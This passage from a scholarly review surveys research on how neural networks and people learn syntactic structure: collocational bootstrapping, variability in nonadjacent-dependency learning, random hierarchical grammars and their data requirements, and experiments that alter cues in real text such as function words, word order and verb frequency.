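Even if CHILDES contained associations of the right kind, 1.4 is the best value only for one grammar, one network and one training schedule. There are several reasons to expect the best value to change with a different grammar, network or schedule.

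How predictable a verb's subject is depends on the number of possible subjects as well as on the exponent α. At α = 1.4, the most common of 30 subjects has a share of 41%, but the most common of 1,000 has only 34%. With 1,000 subjects, α would have to be about 1.5 to bring the share back to 41%. If the networks' success depends on that share, the best exponent should rise slightly as the vocabulary grows. If it depends on how many different subjects each verb has, the best exponent could shift differently.

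The size of the corpus affects the upper end of the range. At α = 3, a verb form is expected to occur at least once with only four of its possible subjects. With ten times as many sentences, that number would rise to nine or ten, making the network more likely to form a general class of singular nouns. It might then learn agreement at values of α where it now fails.

Longer training could also let networks learn agreement at lower values of α. At α = 0.5, the most common subject is still about three times as frequent as at α = 0. That signal may be too weak for a network to learn from in 1,200 steps but strong enough in 100,000. Murty and colleagues found that transformers adopted the hierarchical rule long after they had mastered familiar sentences. At α = 0, longer training would help only if the network had an inductive bias toward the hierarchical rule.

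Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had earlier found an optimum that also happened to match natural language. They trained transformers on sequences of labeled handwritten characters and varied how unevenly the characters were distributed. At a Zipf exponent of 1, a network could both remember the labels of common characters and learn the labels of new ones from examples within a sequence. Word frequencies in many languages have roughly the same exponent.

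Chan and colleagues treat the match as a coincidence and give the value only "for this particular training regime". In their other experiments, a larger number of characters favoured learning from the sequence, while longer training tended to favour memory. The balance between the two abilities therefore depended on more than the exponent, and the same may be true of the balance between finding the subject and generalising to new pairs.

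A few sentences in which the verb's form shows which noun is the subject, such as *the dogs near the cat bark*, would probably matter more than any of these factors. A network trained on them depends less on collocations, so it could benefit from the varied pairings at low α, which make it easier to generalise to unseen pairs. The best range of α should therefore extend lower, perhaps to zero.

Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023), in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, trained networks to produce captions such as *two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer* and varied the share of training captions that decided between the same two agreement rules (0%, 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%). When deciding captions were rare, the networks at first preferred the nearest-noun rule. With captions of real photographs, the networks came to prefer the subject rule only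 if the training data included some deciding captions.

That study also tested the effect of meaning by giving some networks the picture that belonged to each caption, which shows that the rectangles are playing and not the circle. The pictures sped up learning of the subject rule when they were simple drawings but made no substantial difference when they were photographs. As Hobbs and McCoy point out, words related in meaning also tend to occur together, so a child who links *dog* with *barks* could be using either cue, and text alone cannot separate the two.

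Ordinary text without deciding sentences might seem a good test of collocational bootstrapping at its natural strength. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed such sentences from English Wikipedia and trained transformers on the rest in two stages of 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) each. The networks scored 56.0% on agreement tests where guessing gives 50%, and 61.5% when the first stage included sentences of the removed kinds.

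However, the low score is not evidence against the hypothesis, because the filter removed every sentence with a noun between the subject and its verb, whether or not the two nouns matched in number. That includes *the dog on the couch barks*, the kind of sentence in which a collocation can favour the more distant noun. A fair test would remove only the sentences whose nouns differ in number.

In Hobbs and McCoy's grammar, only a plural noun can follow *by the dancers the*, so a network could also use matching nouns to learn, at any value of α, which nouns are plural. English has no such rule, so its learners need other evidence about number, such as *a* or *these*. If that evidence were weak, highly predictable subjects might cause problems at a lower α than they did in this experiment.

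### When the word in between varies

Psychologists had already found that variability helps people learn a relation between separated words, but they varied the words in between. Gómez (2002), in *Variability and detection of invariant structure*, played strings of three nonsense words, such as *pel kicey jic*, to adults and 18-month-old infants. The first word always determined the third. The middle word carried no information about either, and Gómez varied the number of different middle words.

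Adults heard 2, 6, 12 or 24 different middle words. Each middle word followed *pel* 50% of the time when there were 2 and 4% of the time when there were 24. Both adults and infants learned the relation between the first and third words only when the neighbouring words were least predictable, whereas learners who attend to neighbouring words should do best with few middle words. Gómez argues that people look for whatever stays constant, and a constant pair stands out most when the word between its members keeps changing.

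In *Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning* (2003), Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 students and added a condition with only one middle word. Everyone heard 432 strings, so each pair of first and third words occurred 144 times in every condition. Accuracy was close to 100% with one middle word, fell with two, and was high again with 24. When the words appeared on a screen instead, the differences were smaller and this U-shaped pattern was not significant.

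Students who heard only one middle word could have memorised the three complete strings. To rule this out, Onnis, Monaghan and colleagues (2004), in *Variability is the spice of learning*, used new middle words in half of the test strings. Accuracy was again lower with 2 middle words than with 1 or 24.

A second experiment removed the pauses between words, so that listeners also had to find where each word began. Twenty students heard ten minutes of continuous syllables and then chose between two kinds of three-syllable sequence. One kept a familiar first and last syllable around a new middle one, and the other ran across a word boundary. Students who had heard three different middle syllables chose the sequence with the new middle syllable 41.9% of the time, significantly below chance, while those who had heard 24 chose it 63.3% of the time.

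Later evidence is somewhat less clear. In *Impaired statistical learning of non-adjacent dependencies in adolescents with specific language impairment*, Hsu, Tomblin and Christiansen (2014) tested 60 adolescents with typical language skills and 60 with a language impairment. With 24 middle words, the typical group accepted 79% of correct strings and 49% of incorrect ones, a difference of 30 points. The difference was 16 points with 2 middle words and 13 with 12. But the overall analysis found no significant effect of the number of middle words, so the study gives stronger evidence that adolescents can learn the relation under high variability than that variability improves learning. The impaired group did not reliably learn it in any condition.

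The experiments with people and with networks tested different kinds of variability. In the nonsense languages, each first word had exactly one partner, as in Hobbs and McCoy's case with one subject per verb, and only the material in between varied. In the networks' grammar, the pairing varied, and the nouns in between were always drawn uniformly from a set of 30. People did worst at an intermediate level of variability in the material in between, and networks did best at an intermediate level of variability in the pairing, so the results do not conflict.

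The tests of people and networks also address different parts of the hypothesis. Gómez's learners, even the students who heard new middle words in the test, were judging pairs they had already heard many times. Such results support the idea that people can detect which separated words belong together. They do not show that people also form a rule for pairs they have never heard, which is what the networks were tested for.

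If the same principle applies to networks, the evenly distributed distractors may have made the subject unusually easy to find. In English, a noun inside a phrase is often related to the verb itself, as *lake* is in *the boats on the lake sail*. Rohde and Plaut varied how closely a relative clause suited the noun it modified, but neither they nor Hobbs and McCoy varied how strongly a distractor predicts the main verb. If *lake* predicts *sail* nearly as well as *boats* does, even highly predictable subjects do little to help a learner decide which noun the verb agrees with.

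## Random grammars and the amount of data needed to recover hidden structure

Hobbs and McCoy found their best exponent by training networks at many values and comparing the results. Researchers rarely have another option with a grammar modelled on English, because the correlations between words depend on many choices about nouns, verbs and phrases. Some physicists have therefore given up the resemblance to English and let a program draw the rules at random. A single random grammar is as irregular as a handwritten one, but the typical properties of random grammars follow from a few numbers, such as the size of the vocabulary and the number of rules. A theorist can use these numbers to calculate how strongly words correlate, and so predict, before training a network, how many sentences it will need.

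### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced a family of random grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. Five numbers determine the form of a grammar:

- L is the number of levels of rules between the root symbol and the words.
- v is the number of different symbols at each level, including the words.
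- n is the number of different root symbols.
- s is the number of symbols in every expansion.
- m is the number of expansions for each symbol, all equally likely.

A program draws the expansions at random, but no two symbols can share an expansion. Every sentence has s^L words and the same tree shape. The m expansions of a symbol are interchangeable, much as *the dog* and *a cat* can both be the subject of *sleeps*.

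In the original task, a network predicts the root symbol of a sentence. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) removes the root-symbol labels and trains networks to predict the last word of a sentence from the earlier ones.

### A two-level example

The following grammar has two levels (L = 2), two expansions per symbol (m = 2), two symbols per expansion (s = 2) and three symbols at each level (v = n = 3). The words are *a*, *b* and *c*.

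| Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Root 1 | PQ or QR |
| Root 2 | PP or RQ |
| Root 3 | QP or RR |
| P | *ab* or *ca* |
| Q | *bb* or *ac* |
| R | *cc* or *ba* |

Root 1 can become PQ and then *abac*. The grammar generates 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 sentences, out of 81 possible strings of four words. A learner that sees only these sentences can still count which last words follow each opening pair:

| Opening pair | Last word *a* | Last word *b* | Last word *c* |
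|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| *ca* | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| *bb* | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| *ac* | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| *cc* | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| *ba* | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Both *ab* and *ca* come from P. The second half of the sentence depends on P and not on which pair expressed it, so the two pairs must have identical rows. The learner recovers P, Q and R without seeing them by grouping pairs with identical rows. It puts *ab* and *ac* in different groups although they begin with the same word.

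The groups also let the learner predict sentences it has never seen. After *bba*, the last word must be *b*, because only P or R can follow Q, and *ab* is their only expansion that begins with *a*. Once the learner has grouped *ac* with *bb*, it can also predict *b* after *aca*, even if *acab* was missing from training. In a deeper grammar, it could treat the groups as words and repeat the procedure one level up.

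Two hidden symbols could have the same row by chance, but this becomes unlikely in larger random grammars. Cagnetta and colleagues also built grammars in which every expansion was equally common under every root symbol, so no count could distinguish the groups. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters along the whole input, and matched the layers to the grammar's tree. Even after training on more than 90% of all possible sentences, the networks did little better than guessing, especially when the vocabulary had more than two words. Such networks therefore need more than a hierarchy to learn from, since these sentences still had a tree.

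### How much data each level requires

For the task of naming the root symbol, the number of training sentences needed is approximately:

P* ≈ n · m^L

With n = m = v = 8, L = 3 and s = 2, this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 of the 16.8 million sentences the grammar can generate. Convolutional networks with more layers than the grammar has levels needed about the predicted number of sentences to bring their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. At about the same number, replacing a pair of words with an interchangeable pair no longer changed their internal states. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial share of all the sentences.

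The formula comes from comparing a correlation with the random error in estimating it. This error is proportional to 1/√P, where P is the number of sentences, so detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as many sentences.

When the task is to predict the last word, the correlations weaken with distance. If s = 2, the last word has the same parent symbol as the word before it, the same grandparent as the two words before that, and the same great-grandparent as the four before those. Each additional level divides the typical correlation by m and therefore multiplies the data needed by m². Cagnetta and Wyart derive the number of sentences that reveals correlations through a common ancestor ℓ levels up:

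P(ℓ) = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

One of their examples has v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, so each sentence has eight words. The last column below comes from their estimate of how many last words remain possible.

| Level ℓ | Earlier words the learner can use | Sentences needed | Last words still possible, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 341 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 21,845 | 3.1 |
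| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

With 10,000 sentences, a learner can detect the last word's correlation with its immediate neighbour, but sampling error hides its correlations with the six words before that. A small corpus has the same effect as a short context window. Transformers trained on these grammars improved in steps, roughly at the predicted numbers of sentences. When the researchers cut the input to fewer words, improvement stopped at the corresponding step.

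A learner that memorised whole sequences instead of grouping them would need far more data. For a grammar with the same settings and a fourth level, it would have to see about 10¹⁵ different sentences, while the formula gives about 90 million.

Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the link between distance and data on text from Shakespeare and Wikipedia, split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell smoothly with distance t, roughly as 1/t^1.4. This implies that doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text (2^2.8). Transformers with different context windows stopped improving at points that fit this relation. The result supports the link between distance and data, but correlations could decay this way without a tree like the model's.

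### When the tree is not fixed

In the Random Hierarchy Model, phrases always occupy the same positions (the third and fourth words, for example, always form a phrase), so the learner doesn't have to find where they begin. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, by Jack Parley, Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart, removes this simplification. Each hidden symbol has m₂ expansions into two symbols and m₃ into three, and the program chooses a two-symbol or three-symbol expansion with equal probability. With three levels, a sentence has 8 to 27 words, and a 16-word sentence can have 96 different tree shapes.

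Two neighbouring words may now form a phrase, belong to a three-word phrase, or be separated by a phrase boundary. English has similar local ambiguities. In *the complex houses soldiers*, the first three words look like a noun phrase, but the sentence is grammatical only if *houses* is the verb.

How often such ambiguities affect the whole sentence depends on f, the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that are valid expansions. At low f, false analyses usually fail before they reach the root, so a long sentence has only one possible root symbol. At high f, many false analyses reach the root, so a sentence can have several possible root symbols. The researchers estimate the threshold at f = 3/8. They studied learning below it, reasoning that natural sentences are rarely ambiguous as a whole.

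They propose a learning algorithm that receives sentences and their root symbols, but no information about phrases:

1. Measure how strongly each pair and triple of neighbouring words correlates with each root symbol, regardless of its position in the sentence.
2. Group the pairs with proportional correlations. Each group contains the two-word expansions of one hidden symbol, while pairs that are not phrases have almost no correlation and drop out.
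3. For each triple *abc*, subtract the correlations of *ab* and *bc*, divided by v, and group the triples by what remains. The subtraction is necessary because *abc* may correlate with the root only because *ab* or *bc* is a phrase.
4. Mark every place in the sentences where a hidden symbol could have produced the words.
5. Treat the marked symbols as words and repeat the procedure one level up.

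Some of the marks in step 4 are false, but a false mark can arise from many unrelated configurations, whose correlations with the root largely cancel when the vocabulary is large. Correlations between the root and neighbouring pairs and triples are therefore enough to recover the whole grammar.

The weakest correlation the algorithm has to measure involves the triples of words at the bottom of the tree, so it determines how much data is needed:

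P* ∝ 8^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

The number of three-symbol expansions, m₃, appears only once, although such expansions can occur at every level. This is because the strongest correlations between a triple and the root involve two-symbol expansions at all the higher levels, where there are fewer alternatives.

The formula gives proportions, not absolute numbers, so Parley and colleagues tested how the amount of data needed grows with the vocabulary. If f = 1/v, then m₂ stays at 1 and m₃ = v, so doubling the vocabulary should take four times as many sentences. If f stays at 1/4 in a grammar with three levels, doubling the vocabulary should take 32 times as many. Convolutional networks matched both predictions closely. In grammars where f = 1/v, with two and three levels, the data needed by a transformer and by a network designed for the task also grew as predicted. The transformer needed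 the most sentences and the network designed for the task needed the fewest.

The tests do not establish that the networks use the proposed mechanism, because a different procedure limited by the same correlations would need data in the same proportion. A summary for general readers nevertheless concludes that they do use it. The paper notes that the theory does not describe how training adjusts the weights. The networks also learned from root labels, which a language model does not receive, though the researchers expect a similar formula to hold for next-word prediction.

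### What a trained transformer stores

Parsers usually analyze such a sentence by filling in a table of which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of words, starting with short stretches and combining them into longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for traces of this procedure in trained transformers. Their main grammars have seven levels of symbols, counting the root and the words, with three different symbols at each level below the root. The strings are typically 200 to 350 symbols long and locally very ambiguous.

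They trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture to predict the next symbol, using 4.9 billion symbols in total. They then fitted linear functions to predict, from the last layer's hidden states, which hidden symbols stood above each word. On the hardest grammar, accuracy for a network version that encodes the relative distance between words was between 92.9% and 100%, depending on the level. The same method reached only 45% to 71% with an untrained network. Information about a phrase was stored at or right next to its last word.

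The attention weights also resembled the table-filling procedure. Suppose words 1 to 5 form one phrase, words 6 to 9 form another, and the two form a larger phrase. To combine them at word 9, a network has to retrieve what it stored at word 5. After subtracting the average attention at each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the ends of phrases attended most strongly to the ends of adjacent phrases. These findings show that the network has the necessary information in suitable places but, like Elman's plots of clause depth, do not establish that its predictions depend on it.

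### The order in which networks learn the parts

Allen-Zhu and Li also tracked their standard GPT-2 network during training. The table shows how accurately the linear functions recovered the hidden symbols at five levels. The first row comes from an untrained network with relative distances.

| Training steps | Just above the words | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Just below the root |
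|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| 2,500 | 99.5% | 84.2% | 57.2% | 59.9% | 68.7% |
| 25,000 | 100% | 97.2% | 90.6% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 80.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |

The network learned the lower levels first, as Cagnetta and Wyart's formula would suggest, but without sharp steps between levels. It continued to improve on the lower levels while learning the higher ones.

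Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, reached a different conclusion by dividing a grammar into subgrammars. A subgrammar consists of a hidden symbol and everything that can develop from it, such as the rules for noun phrases in a grammar of sentences. The researchers prove that the divergence between a language model's predictions and the true probabilities is a sum over the subgrammars. If the model treats a subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs, the sum takes a simple form:

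D = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₖDₖ

Here Dᵢ is the model's divergence on subgrammar i, and pᵢ is the probability that this subgrammar occurs. For example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and divergences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.25.

The sum could fall because its terms shrink one at a time or because they all shrink together, so it does not by itself determine the order of learning. In experiments with small transformers, all the terms shrank together. The researchers contrast this with Cagnetta and Wyart's stages, noting that their own grammars can be recursive and that their own networks predict every word instead of only the last.

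Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also predicted every symbol, yet learned the lower levels first, so predicting every word is probably not the whole explanation. The two results may concern different parts of the tree. In one of Schulz and colleagues' main experiments, the three subgrammars appear one after another in the sentence, and none has to be learned before another. A network could learn all three in parallel and still learn each from the bottom up.

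Schulz and colleagues also tested a form of "starting small" by training networks on one subgrammar before the full grammar. This improved the final result only when the network was very small relative to the grammar.

The probabilities of the rules can also determine whether there are stages at all. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) uses grammars in which a symbol can become any pair of symbols, with random, unequal probabilities. One setting controls whether many pairs are reasonably likely (a dense grammar) or only a handful are (a sparse one). Transformers had to predict the last word of four-word sentences.

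| Grammar | Steps to learn from the neighbouring word | Steps to learn from all three words | Effect of doubling the vocabulary V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | proportional to V | proportional to V³ | 2 and 8 times as many steps |
| Sparse | proportional to √V | proportional to √V | about 1.4 times as many steps for both |

Hierarchical structure does not always lead to learning in stages. With 48 words and a dense grammar, the network used only the neighbouring word for most of its training, but with a sparse grammar it learned to use all three words at almost the same time.

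Another 2026 experiment seems to reverse the order by finding that a transformer learns the most abstract patterns first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, generated their corpus from a grammar with four sentence patterns:

- M N₁ P₁₁ Q₁₁
- M N₁ P₁₂ Q₁₂
- M N₂ P₂₁ Q₂₁
- M N₂ P₂₂ Q₂₂

Each symbol stands for a set of words, and an unrelated word at the start or end of the sentence prevents the network from relying on fixed positions. The network's word vectors separated the P words from the Q words by step 24,000. Each of these classes split in two according to the first index by step 69,000, and again according to the second by step 134,000.

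"Abstract" here means a broad class of words, not a high position in a tree, so the finding does not contradict the others. The network may learn the broad class before the narrower ones because the corpus contains more evidence for it. The first index connects the N, P and Q words, while the second connects only P and Q, which gives the network fewer clues to the narrower classes. Cagnetta and Wyart's networks also first learned the structure with the strongest correlations.

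### What the random grammars leave out

In the Random Hierarchy Model, all expansions of a symbol are equally likely, but in English some constructions are far more common than others. Cagnetta and colleagues expected that unequal frequencies might produce several characteristic amounts of data instead of one. The difference between dense and sparse grammars shows that expansion probabilities can affect the order of learning as well as its speed.

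The trees also have a fixed depth, even in the version by Parley and colleagues. A symbol cannot contain another symbol of its own kind, so there are no clauses inside clauses like those in Elman's grammar. This may leave out much of the difficulty. In Schulz and colleagues' recursive grammars, deep recursion was the main problem for transformers that otherwise performed well.

English phrases may be easier to identify than phrases from random grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that an adverb followed by an adjective nearly always forms an adjective phrase. They found that networks with only about 100,000 weights could learn a grammar derived from parsed English sentences, while networks much smaller than GPT-2 could not learn their hardest artificial grammar.

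Random grammars also lack word meanings. Once the hidden symbol above a phrase is known, the words in the phrase give no further information about the rest of the sentence. Collocational bootstrapping depends on links between particular words, so the formulas cannot predict how much text it would require.

In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained a tree-shaped model to learn its hidden features from TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-generated stories. The model's predictions were about as good as possible for sequences of up to roughly eight tokens, but deep transformers did better on longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested. Das and colleagues caution that the gap may be due to how they trained the model rather than its tree structure.

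## Changing one cue in real text instead of writing a grammar

Researchers who start from real text can keep the word meanings, recursion and uneven frequencies that random grammars leave out. They alter or remove one regularity, train a network from scratch on each version of the text, and compare what the networks learn.

Editing real text gives researchers less control than writing a grammar. Nobody knows the grammar behind English text, so nobody can calculate the ideal predictions or be sure of finding every sentence that is relevant to a rule. A single edit can also change several cues. Deleting every *the* removes a sign that a noun is coming, but it also shortens the sentences and moves verbs closer to their objects.

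### Function words in 186 languages

Psychologists have proposed that three properties of function words, such as *the*, *of* and *is*, might help a learner find the structure of a sentence. Function words are very frequent, each goes with particular kinds of phrase, and they tend to come at the edge of a phrase, as *the* does in *the old garden*. Most of the evidence for these properties came from English, so Yang and colleagues measured them in the 186 languages of Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated with word categories and the grammatical links between words.

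For frequency, they compared function words' share of the vocabulary with their share of the running text. Across the languages, a small set of function words made up a disproportionately large part of the text. For the link to phrase types, they calculated how hard it is to guess the category of a linked word from a word's own category y:

H(X | Y = y) = −Σ p(x | y) log₂ p(x | y)

Here p(x | y) is the probability that a word has category x, given that it is linked to a word of category y. Determiners would have a value of 0 bits if they were linked only to nouns, and a category linked equally often to four others would have a value of 2 bits. The average was lower for function words than for content words in every language.

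The team measured position less directly because the annotations do not mark phrases. They inferred where phrases begin and end, partly with assumptions based on English. They left out auxiliaries and pronouns, for which this inference often fails, and compared the remaining function words only with adjectives and numerals. The median share of words at a phrase edge was 95% for the function words and 58% for the adjectives and numerals. The lowest figure for function words was 55%, in Korean.

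### Six altered versions of Wikipedia

To test whether these properties matter for learning, Yang and colleagues altered a 76-million-word training text from English Wikipedia. They changed 116 determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliaries but left pronouns unchanged, because changing them would have removed subjects and objects. The last two columns show accuracy on minimal pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

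| Function words | Example | 5-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural | *a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden* | 55.5% | 72.7% |
| five in total, one per category | *the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden* | 55.4% | 70.9% |
| about 1,200, ten invented words for each original | *thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden* | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| moved from the phrase edge to the word they depend on | *a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden* | 54.5% | 69.7% |
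| determined by the next word | *by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden* | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| random | *by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden* | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| none | *dog happily chasing dog garden* | 54.1% | 60.7% |

Each transformer used the GPT-2 Small architecture and trained for ten epochs on one version of the text, with three random seeds per version. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, so its results show how well a model can do using only short word sequences.

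The minimal pairs came from BLiMP, a collection covering 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in English. Yang and colleagues edited the test sentences as they had the training text. One pair contrasts *brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him* with the same sentence ending in *himself*. Without function words, both sentences begin *brian thought rebecca criticizing*. The team dropped the kinds of contrast that depend on a function word, such as *this sketch* against *this sketches*. If an edit made the two sentences of a pair identical, they removed that pair from the tests for every version, so all the networks were tested on the same underlying pairs.

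Comparing perplexities would have been simpler but misleading, because each edit changes how predictable the text is. If a program chose each function word uniformly at random from 116, a network's average surprisal on those words could not fall below log₂ 116, or about 6.9 bits, however much grammar it had learned. With only one determiner left, choosing the right determiner takes no knowledge. The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown for altered Wikipedia text, though Jumelet and Zuidema could estimate it for their generated corpus.

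A similar problem may have affected a check on whether the networks had learned their own versions. Each network had to pick the sentence in its own version from seven candidates, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. The network with five function words was right 99% of the time, but the one with 1,200 was right only 6% of the time. A score that far below chance suggests that the network assigned higher probability to some of the other candidates for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as their being shorter.

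On the minimal pairs, every altered version scored significantly below natural text except the one with five function words, which scored 1.8 points lower, a marginal difference (p = .08). Breaking the link between function words and phrase types lowered scores by 5.3 or 5.7 points, while moving the words or making each one rarer lowered them by 3.0. The 5-gram model's scores varied by only 3.3 points across the versions, so short word sequences explain little of the difference between the transformers.

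Yang and colleagues conclude that function words help most when they are frequent enough to be reliable but varied enough to be informative. The evidence that a learner needs variety is weak. Much of the loss with five function words came from subject-verb agreement, where accuracy fell from 68.5% to 58.9%. English function words such as *a*, *these*, *is* and *are* mark number, but the five-word version replaces every determiner with *the* and every auxiliary with *will*, which do not. The version with 1,200 words keeps this information, because each invented word stands for only one original, and its accuracy on agreement fell only to 65.6%. The loss with five words may therefore have come from missing evidence about which nouns are plural, rather than from the lack of variety itself. A version with separate singular and plural determiners and auxiliaries would help to test this.

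The edit also made some tests easier. With five function words, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on sentences in which a word at the front belongs to a later gap, such as questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller set of words that can fill the front position.

They also tested whether trained networks use function words. Deleting these words from the test sentences hurt the network trained on natural text most and the networks trained on text whose function words were random or determined by the next word least. This fits the idea that networks rely on function words that carry information about structure. But deletion gives a network sentences unlike any in its training data. When the researchers instead left the words in place and blocked attention to and from them, the results varied more between runs.

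### Word order and case

In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) changed the order of subjects, verbs and objects in newspaper sentences. In the subject-object-verb version, *the man eats the apples* becomes *the man the apples eats*. Linguists had already parsed the sentences by hand, which avoided the errors of an automatic parser. An LSTM read the words on both sides of a missing verb and predicted whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

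The table shows the results for subjects, averaged over four runs. An attractor is a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

| Order | Sentences with an attractor | Correct for the subject |
|---|---|---|
| object-verb-subject | 8% | 95.7% |
| subject-verb-object | 13% | 95.4% |
| verb-subject-object | 7% | 95.1% |
| object-subject-verb | 15% | 93.6% |
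| subject-object-verb | 78% | 90.6% |
| verb-object-subject | 70% | 89.5% |

The networks did worst when the object came between the subject and the verb. In these versions, the edit had changed both the word order and the number of attractors, so these results alone cannot show whether the network is biased toward nearby words or the altered text was harder.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore removed every sentence with a direct object from the training data for the two difficult orders. This left the subject as the only argument of its verb, so the data no longer showed whether the subject is the argument farther from the verb or the nearer one. When the networks were then tested on sentences whose object differed in number from the subject, they were right about the subject only 60.3% and 48.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% and 94.0% when the object and subject had the same number.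 The networks had thus often taken the nearer argument for the subject. Other nouns, such as *losers* in *the gap between winners and losers will grow*, caused fewer errors. The networks still got 79.2% and 83.1% of those sentences right, so they had not simply learned to choose the nearest noun.

In another experiment, the team added suffixes to the nouns. When word order varied freely from sentence to sentence, accuracy for subjects was 88.6% without suffixes, 96.0% with suffixes that marked only number, and 99.2% with suffixes that marked both number and grammatical role. Most of the improvement therefore came from marking a verb's nouns, even with a suffix that did not show which one was the subject.

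### How often a verb occurs in each form

A network may get a verb form wrong because the form is rare, or because the verb's other form is much more common. These two conditions usually occur together in real text. To separate them, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, removed from Wikipedia every sentence containing any of 60 verbs, then put back a chosen number of sentences for each verb form. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, on the resulting text.

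In one series, the singular and plural forms were equally common, each occurring between 1 and 10,000 times, and errors fell steadily as frequency rose. In another, one form's frequency was fixed at 100 or 1,000 occurrences while the other's varied from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the form with the fixed frequency rose as the other form became more common. Absolute and relative frequency therefore have separate effects.

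Wei and colleagues then trained classifiers to recover a verb's number from the network's internal vectors. The classifiers did worse on rare verbs, but the frequency of the competing form made no clear difference. The network may not have learned which form of a rare verb is plural. When one form is much more common than the other, the network appears to encode the verb's number but still favors the common form.

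Before altering any frequencies, the team tested whether BERT has just memorised which nouns and verbs occur together. On ordinary sentences whose subject and verb had never appeared together in training, BERT's error rate was 8.8%, compared with the 50% expected from a predictor that relied on memorised pairs. BERT therefore doesn't rely on memorisation alone, and the frequency effects show that it doesn't apply a rule that treats all words alike either.

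### Removing or adding sentences

In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove the sentences that directly show a grammatical phenomenon and test what a network can learn from the rest. Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 phenomena, with a separate filter for each. Accuracy on BLiMP generally fell only a little, so the remaining text must have contained indirect evidence. The method alone does not show which sentences supplied it.

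In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences in the same text, again English Wikipedia. They trained networks on the full corpus and estimated how strongly each sentence supported the right answers. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) and trained again. For all 15 phenomena, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 points.

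One test pair ended *a lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate* with either the correct *themselves* or the incorrect *itself*. An influential training sentence was *Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves*, which has a reflexive and its subject but no relative clause between them. Such partial matches were common. The removed sentences met the structural conditions in a phenomenon's filter at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

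Some of the largest losses were on contrasts that the networks had barely learned before any removal, including one on which they scored only 31%. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters missed, so part of what they call indirect evidence may be direct.

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, made the opposite edit, adding sentences to test whether networks fail on some constructions because training text contains too few examples. With enough examples, small models improved substantially on phenomena that language models usually handle badly. The one exception they report is the kind of contrast in the sentence about the patients and the couch, where accuracy stayed below chance. A network that linked the reflexive to the nearest noun would fail in this way.

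### Verbs that resist the passive

Most English verbs that take an object can be made passive, but *one hour was lasted by the meeting* is ungrammatical. Learners cannot infer this just from never having heard the sentence, because they accept *the editor was defenestrated by the writer*, which they have probably never heard either. This is an example of Baker's paradox, which Elman had hoped to explain through failed predictions.

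Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, compared two explanations of how learners come to know that some verbs can't be used in the passive. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, learners who often meet a verb in the active but not in the passive gradually conclude that its passive is ungrammatical. According to the affectedness hypothesis, the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes some change, unlike "last" in "The meeting lasted an hour." In ordinary English, verbs with unaffected objects are also rare in the passive, so we cannot tell from observation alone which hypothesis is right.

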